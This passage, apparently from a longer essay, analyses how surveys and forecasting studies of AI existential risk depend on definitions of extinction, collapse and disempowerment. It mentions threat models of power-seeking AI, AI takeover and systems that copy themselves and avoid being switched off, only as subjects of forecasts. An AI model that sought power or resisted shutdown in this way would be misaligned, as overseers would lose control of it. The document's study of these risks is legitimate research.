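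Since researchers can give such different answers to similar questions about machines, they may also interpret "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" very differently. The likely interpretations for the four invented cases are as follows.

- **10 per cent case:** not included, because people recover and keep control of their future.
- **Collapse case:** included if the survivors die out, and probably if they never rebuild, but not if they recover.
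- **Stagnation case:** unclear, because people without advanced technology are permanently less powerful but still govern themselves.
- **Dictatorship case:** unclear, because most people lose all power but a few humans keep it.

The collapse case could noticeably affect the results, because two researchers who expect the same accident and the same number of deaths could give very different answers if they disagree about the survivors' chances of rebuilding. The survey didn't include a question about those chances.

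AI Impacts added disempowerment to the question to cover outcomes that effectively end humanity without killing everyone, and it can't say how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. It thinks extinction's share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other outcomes. It warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead people, but many headlines about the 2023 survey still reported a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

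### Objections to the framing

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects criticism of the 2023 survey from AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk to a survey about how much to worry. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part because the questions asked about extinction without describing how it would happen.

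Other critics in the article worry about who runs the survey and who answers it. AI Impacts has received money from organizations connected with effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its priorities. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face points out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and she suspects that busy senior researchers are less likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question.

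AI Impacts has good evidence that worried people did not dominate the sample. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of the people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Even if the other 5 per cent had all been the least worried people, the medians on the extinction questions would barely have changed. AI Impacts also found the same median, 5 per cent, among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

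That last result rules out committed activists as the source of the 5 per cent, but it also means that people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same answer as everybody else. Five per cent may be what many people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. AI Impacts replies that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, and that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent.

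The format of the answer can matter as much as the question. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than other participants'. AI Impacts finds the result surprising, knows of no replication, and rightly notes that the lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. Even so, the result is a reason not to put much weight on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

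None of these replies answers van Erven's complaint, which is about meaning. A question about one scenario, such as a reckless agent shutting down power grids across the world, would be easier to interpret, but a survey would need many such questions to cover the whole risk. Specific questions might also raise the answers, since the highest median came from the only one of the three versions that named a specific problem, the inability to control AI.

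### Surveys of other people with other words

Surveys of people who work on AI risk have usually found higher figures, partly because these people are more worried and partly because the questions are different. In 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working in the field, and 44 replied. They estimated the chance that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20 per cent for too little technical research on AI safety, and 30 per cent for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted.

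The phrase "drastically less than it could have been" is close to Bostrom's definition, and it predictably confused respondents. One said it could describe either the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that might have been better still, and tried to "split the difference" by answering 20 per cent. Another answered 50 per cent to the second question but thought 15 per cent might be more accurate on the narrowest plausible reading. Even the person who wrote the questions had an unusual threshold: he would count losing a tenth of the reachable galaxies as a clear existential catastrophe. Ord's wording, on which very little potential remains, implies a far larger loss.

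Another team surveyed 75 people from some of the same organizations that year. It gave them Bostrom's 2013 definition and asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was 10 per cent and the mean 23 per cent. This team also counted deliberate misuse of AI, so its figures should have been higher than those for the MIRI researcher's second question, but they were lower. One reason is that MIRI staff, who gave very high estimates, made up a larger share of the first survey. The second team also had people choose from a list of probabilities, with 14 choices below 10 per cent and only two above 90 per cent, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

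The wording of a February 2026 survey was closer to AI Impacts' wording. Fifty-nine leaders and researchers who were about to attend a meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among the AI researchers in December 2024. Since the wording was similar, most of the difference is probably due to who answered, although "similarly permanent and severe" is narrower than "permanent" alone.

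The highest figures come from people who attended a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent, on a question adapted from one by AI Impacts. The audience had chosen to come, the question contained an extra remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and people picked a range instead of writing a number. AI had also advanced in the more than two years since the 2023 survey. With so many differences, the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to wording.

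### Catastrophes far smaller than extinction

Some experts have estimated the chance of much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, including dangerous capabilities, concentration of power and false information. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 if current practices continued. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

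The accident in the 10 per cent case would kill 830 times as many people as that threshold requires. But a financial crash that killed nobody could also qualify, so the threshold covers events that no definition of existential catastrophe includes. NDTV reports the study alongside Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans, and introduces it by saying that not all estimates are so alarming. It then gives the result as a single 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, although the study's figure applied to each of 18 risks separately. If those risks were independent, the chance that at least one led to catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. They surely overlap, so the combined chance is lower, but readers can't work it out from the single figure NDTV gives.

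Other researchers asked about worry instead of probability. In a survey reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent of AI researchers named out-of-control AI threatening human existence as their biggest worry. The most common answers were malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) and misinformation (9 per cent). Responsible AI UK presents the result as a correction to media hype about existential risk.

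Portfolio points out that the result doesn't contradict AI Impacts' figures. A person can think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing humanity's future and still worry more about misinformation, which they see every day. Similarly, in AI Impacts' own 2024 survey, some 83 per cent of respondents thought AI that makes false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 per cent felt that way about a very powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. The share of AI researchers counted as worried about existential risk can therefore be 3 per cent, about half or most of them, depending on whether "worried" means that it is their greatest worry, that it is a serious worry or that they give it a probability above zero.

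### Whether experts disagree about words or facts

To find the beliefs behind the disagreement, Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers who had published on machine learning, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

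This disagreement would survive Chalmers's test, because the two groups would still disagree about whether an off switch will work if they stopped using "existential risk" and "doom". It is also closely related to the distinction between reckless and power-seeking agents. A person who regards AI as a tool has little reason to fear a permanent AI takeover but could still expect an accident like the 10 per cent case, because a tool can do enormous damage if used carelessly. Field's statements refer only to "catastrophic risks", so they don't separate these fears. In his sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

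Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the argument that agents will seek power because it helps with almost any goal, and 63 per cent of his respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among respondents who knew the related idea of scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always switch AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

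The evidence for this explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only 0.23. The cause could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme. Field also gave each participant a short text to read. Texts arguing that AI is dangerous changed opinions only slightly, but one would expect a larger change if lack of information were the main problem.

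### Differences of value

People who use the same words and expect the same events can still disagree. One of their most important disagreements is about how much the far future counts. Suppose a person gives each year 1 per cent less weight than the year before. If every year would be equally good, the years more than a century from now hold about 37 per cent of the future's value. A permanent world dictatorship that began in a hundred years could then destroy at most 37 per cent of the total, even if it made every later year worthless. That is below a 50 per cent threshold for an existential catastrophe. Somebody who gives every year equal weight, and expects humanity to last for a billion years, would say that the same dictatorship destroyed almost all of the future's value.

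If surveyed, these two people would give the same probability of a permanent world dictatorship but different probabilities that the future loses most of its value, which was in effect the question in the 2021 surveys. Some of the apparent disagreement between AI companies, the public and people who work on existential risk may come from how much weight they give the far future, since early writers on existential risk gave it unusually great weight. No survey here measured that weight, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement it explains.

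A survey can separate questions of fact from questions of value by describing an outcome without words like "drastic" or "catastrophe", asking how likely it is, and only then asking how bad it would be. Some forecasting panels have taken the first step by defining the outcome as a specific number of deaths. AI Impacts' wording only partly separates the two, because "extinction" is a matter of fact, but respondents have to make some value judgement to decide which kinds of disempowerment are "similarly" severe.

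Agreement about probabilities wouldn't settle what to do either. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, 34 per cent of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, 34 per cent if it progressed more slowly, and 29 per cent if it kept its current speed. People with the same estimate of the risk may disagree about how much good AI would do, whether slowing down would make it safer, or what a given risk justifies. One reader of Hanania's article thinks that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same response, because both are far too high. Another points out that an estimate may be low because it assumes that governments will act, in which case it isn't a reason for them to do nothing.

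## Forecasting studies that fix the definition first

If people disagreed about AI risk mainly because they used "existential catastrophe" for different outcomes, their estimates should get much closer once everyone answered the same precise question. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) make it possible to check this, because both defined disasters by numbers, such as a death toll or a level of world output, and asked the same people about more than one disaster.

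### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The earlier study was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its two main groups were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and experts in fields related to existential risk. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

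In the tournament, a "catastrophe" meant that more than 10 per cent of people died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Under the second definition, forecasters don't need to predict what a small group of survivors will do. An accident that left 8,300 people alive would not count as extinction, however poor their prospects, unless their number later fell below 5,000.

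The table gives the median estimates for AI by 2100 from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the report on FRI's second study.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13 per cent | 12 per cent | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent | 7.9 |

The superforecasters' median forecast is 5.6 times as high for catastrophe as for extinction, and the experts' is 4 times as high. The choice of definition therefore affects the forecast almost as much as the choice of forecasters.

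Comparing the figures without their definitions can easily exaggerate or hide the disagreement between the groups. The experts' figure for catastrophe is 32 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, but this combines a factor of about 5.6 from the difference in definitions with another of about 5.6 from the difference between the groups. The superforecasters' 2.13 per cent for catastrophe looks close to the experts' 3 per cent for extinction, although the groups differ more than fivefold when they answer the same question.

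Dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how often it expected a catastrophe to end in extinction. The result is 25 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters. The two groups apparently had similar views about what share of AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, and disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. The estimates are rough because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. They also don't count cases where people survive but never rebuild.

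The deadline also had a large effect. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.0001 per cent, a 200-fold difference. By 2050 the medians were 1.1 and 0.03 per cent, a 37-fold difference, and by 2100 the difference was about 8-fold. The definition of extinction was the same each time, so a longer deadline alone can reduce the ratio between two groups' forecasts.

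### A debate between sceptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a follow-up study to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify evidence that might change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2024, and a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

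The researchers chose 22 people for their opposing views on AI risk. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the researchers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved people for this group.

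Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either of two things:

- human extinction;
- an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below 1 million, continuously for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued in an online forum and spoke in pairs every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

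| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25 per cent | 20 per cent | 2.4 to 55 per cent |
| Sceptics | 0.1 per cent | 0.12 per cent | 0.0001 to 2 per cent |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167. The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to discuss regulation.

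Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well either. At the end, each side summarized the other's best arguments much as the other side had. Both sides used the same definition, yet their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

A few estimates depended on what the definition excluded. One concerned participant gave a lower figure after deciding that some of the danger came from an AI takeover that would not meet the study's criteria. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* thought that extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading.

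### When more than 60 per cent of people die

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI causes more than 60 per cent of humanity to die within a five-year period before 2100. This addressed the possible objection that the sceptics' estimates were low only because killing everyone is so hard. Forecasters could answer without judging whether humanity would recover. The median estimate was 32 per cent among the concerned and 1 per cent among the sceptics.

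The sceptics thought mass death about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe. One of them, quoted under the alias Blake, put existential catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and mass death at 1.5 per cent, and called the death of 60 per cent of humanity "a far, far lower bar than extinction". Blake also pointed out that the question would cover a disaster that would not have happened without recent AI technology. On that reading, a virus that terrorists designed with AI and a nuclear war that AI helped to cause would both count.

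The concerned group's median rose much less, from 20 to 32 per cent. If an existential catastrophe would nearly always involve this many deaths, the concerned group in effect expected about 63 per cent of such disasters to become existential, and the sceptics about 12 per cent. The 167-fold gap is therefore the product of a 32-fold difference over whether AI would kill most people and a roughly 5-fold difference over whether the loss would then be total or permanent.

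As in the tournament, people disagreed more about whether the disaster would happen than about what the survivors could do, although here they also differed noticeably on the second question. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement goes deeper than whether "a very small number of humans" will survive.

### A wider set of outcomes over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers added a survey about outcomes less extreme than extinction. They grouped together the following "bad" outcomes:

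- extinction, whether AI causes it intentionally or unintentionally or people bring it about by misusing AI;
- a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level because of AI;
- a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale on which people rate their own lives, because of misuse, accidents or AI systems with the wrong goals.

The table gives the median chance that at least one of these happens in each period.

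| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1 per cent | 20 per cent |
| At some time before 3023 | 40 per cent | 30 per cent |

The last row is the study's best-known sign of agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it by subtracting each group's median for "none of these outcomes" from 100 per cent. The sceptics' figures for the three separate periods total almost 40 per cent instead of 30, because medians of different questions need not add up.

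The concerned participants expected nearly all of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it later. The two groups could therefore agree on the total danger and still disagree about whether governments needed to act in the next few years.

The separate outcomes show where the groups disagreed most.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
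| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| People misuse AI to cause extinction | 0.5 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| People misuse AI and average well-being falls below 4 out of 10 | 2 per cent | 4 per cent |

The second row is closest to the case of a reckless agent that kills everyone. Both groups thought this less likely than intentional extinction, but their estimates still differed by a factor of 300. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about the last row, which is closest to the dictatorship case. Their median was higher than at least three-quarters of the concerned group's estimates.

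Sceptics also gave relatively more weight to a severe disaster with survivors. In one future they described, AI causes civilization to collapse through war, mass death or economic disaster, but humanity recovers and then either controls AI or doesn't develop it. This resembles the collapse case with a successful recovery, and someone who expected this future would report a low chance of existential catastrophe.

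### How far definitions move the answers

The next table lists the second study's main results. The ratio is the concerned group's median divided by the sceptical group's, and the difference is in percentage points.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20 per cent | 0.12 per cent | 167 | 20 |
| More than 60 per cent die, by 2100 | 32 per cent | 1 per cent | 32 | 31 |
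| Wider set of bad outcomes, by 2100 | 35 per cent | 7.6 per cent | 4.6 | 27 |
| Wider set of bad outcomes, by 3023 | 40 per cent | 30 per cent | 1.3 | 10 |

With the deadline kept at 2100, replacing existential catastrophe with the wider set multiplies the sceptics' median by 63 and the concerned group's by only 1.75. A sceptic's "p(doom)" could therefore be almost anything from 0.1 to 8 per cent, depending on what "doom" means.

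Broadening the definition brings the groups' forecasts closer together as a ratio but moves them further apart in percentage points. The ratio falls from 167 to 4.6, while the difference grows from 20 to 27 percentage points. Lengthening the period as well reduces the ratio to 1.3 and the difference to 10 points.

The ratio and the difference are both legitimate measures. A ratio of 167 means one group should be willing to pay far more than the other to prevent the outcome, all else being equal. A difference of 20 points means they disagree about what happens in at least a fifth of possible futures. The largest possible ratio shrinks as the lower estimate rises, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. If one group says 35 per cent, another group's estimate can't be more than 3 times as high.

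All participants gave both answers under fixed definitions, so the 167-fold gap reflects a disagreement about extinction and unrecoverable collapse, not about the meaning of the terms. The groups disagreed less about the wider set of events. Mixing the two definitions would make their disagreement look larger. If a concerned participant reported 35 per cent for the wider set and a sceptic reported 0.12 per cent for existential catastrophe, they would appear to differ by a factor of about 290, compared with 4.6 if both used the wider set.

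If people restated their claims about AI risk without the disputed word, a large part of their apparent disagreement could disappear, but much would remain. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of at least 5.6 on every question about AI catastrophe or extinction by 2100.

### The four cases under these thresholds

The table applies the thresholds to the four invented cases. It assumes that the deaths happen within five years and before 2100.

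| Case | More than 10 per cent die | More than 60 per cent die | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Wider set of bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent case | On the line | No | No | No |
| Collapse case, if people rebuild | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Collapse case, if they never rebuild | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Stagnation case | On the line | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Dictatorship case | No | No | No | Only if well-being falls far enough |

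The accident in the 10 per cent case kills almost exactly a tenth of humanity, so a few more deaths in the following five years, perhaps from damaged hospitals or failed harvests, would make it a catastrophe under the tournament's definition. No case counts as extinction, because each leaves far more than 5,000 people alive.

The column for extinction or unrecoverable collapse is the most surprising, because a collapse after which nobody ever rebuilt industry might not be an existential catastrophe in this study. In the collapse case, the 830 million survivors would stay below $1 trillion a year only if they each produced less than about $1,200 on average. If the population grew to 3 billion, the most that Rodriguez's sources think subsistence farming could feed, the limit would be about $330 each. A permanent farming society might produce more than that.

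The stagnation case is even less likely to qualify. It starts with about 7.5 billion survivors, who need to produce only about $134 each to keep world output above the threshold. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, it is existential because the stagnation is permanent. It probably belongs to the wider set, because a world that could no longer farm industrially could not feed half of the 2023 population.

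A disaster that people survive is unlikely to meet the population condition, because the survivors would have to last a million years without ever reaching 1 million people. Even if only 800,000 people survived, growth of 1 per cent a year would take them past 1 million in 23 years.

The dictatorship case does not meet the definition at all, since a world regime can rule billions of people and run a rich economy. FRI's researchers had hoped for a definition closer to Ord's, but could not find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's potential. Advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the risk. The figures of 20 and 0.12 per cent are therefore estimates of something much narrower than existential catastrophe in Ord's or Bostrom's sense, and none of the four invented cases clearly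 meets this narrower definition.

### What the groups disagreed about

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90 per cent and the concerned participants at 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned participants thought such systems would probably develop dangerous goals, and that killing everyone would soon stop being difficult. The sceptics thought that only a small share of the goals an AI system might have would require human extinction, and that robotics would advance slowly and people would be slow to adopt new technology.

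The researchers looked for a question that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups' views closer together. The best one they found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median estimates were 25 per cent among the concerned and 1 per cent among the sceptics. They expected the answer to remove only about 5 per cent of the disagreement between a typical pair from the two groups. This disagreement is about power-seeking agents and doesn't depend on how anyone defines a catastrophe.

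*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper, reached a similar conclusion by studying the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It sorts the premises of pessimists and optimists into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, and traces their disagreement about existential risk mainly to the causal premises. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, but the finding fits what FRI's participants said about goals, timing and society's response.

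One question still had an unclear definition. The researchers asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Three sceptics said never. A reader asked whether displacement included people choosing to follow AI advisers that represented their interests, or slowly becoming partly artificial themselves. Some participants didn't regard displacement as bad. The 405-year gap is evidence that the two groups have very different expectations about AI, but it doesn't measure disagreement about when a catastrophe will come.

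### Limits of the comparison

The gap between the groups in the second study partly results from how FRI selected them. It chose people below 1 per cent and people it expected to be above 10 per cent, so a large ratio was certain before anyone made a forecast. A random sample of experts would include many people in between. The selection has less effect on how far each person's answer moves between definitions, but with 11 people in a group, one or two unusual answers can shift the median considerably. The sceptics' final estimates ranged from one in a million to one in fifty.

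The tournament is better in this respect because it did not recruit people for disagreeing about AI. But both of its thresholds count deaths, so it offers no evidence about how experts' and superforecasters' forecasts would compare for a permanent dictatorship or a world that never regained advanced technology.

Neither study measured how bad forecasters thought the outcomes would be, so the results aren't evidence about differences in value. The almost millionfold difference in the 2023 study by Karger and colleagues suggests that the form of the answer can also affect estimates more than any change of definition here.

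The accuracy of these forecasts is also hard to check, because the definition requires a collapse to last a million years and nobody now living could confirm that. The Forecasting Research Institute has instead scored the tournament's shorter-term forecasts. It found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, which covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. That result gives no reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

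Both studies are also old for this field. Participants in the second one answered in spring 2023, before AI agents had broken into real organizations, and some would probably give different estimates today.

### Separate outcomes in newer work

More recent surveys have mostly combined several outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put extinction and severe disempowerment into one probability, as AI Impacts had done. The Delphi study of late 2025 treated each kind of risk separately but did not distinguish recoverable disasters from permanent ones.

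*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the risk into four separate probabilities. Its authors know of no study that has asked experts to estimate them, so they use rough guesses that match well-known estimates of the total risk, such as the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. They point out that two scenarios with the same total risk can differ greatly in economic growth and human welfare.

The paper also reports Ord's estimate of about one in six (17 per cent) as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which is broader. It lists this beside a mean estimate of 5 per cent from the forecasting site Metaculus, as of March 2026, for extinction or near-extinction. Some of the difference between the two estimates must come from their different definitions.

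For a disaster like the collapse case, the most useful missing figure is the chance of recovery. Researchers could estimate it by asking a panel to suppose that an AI accident kills 90 per cent of people, and to forecast how likely the survivors are to have an industrial economy again within a thousand years. The panel would forecast the likelihood of the accident separately. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether forecasters disagree about AI or about the farming, fuel and population that recovery depends on.
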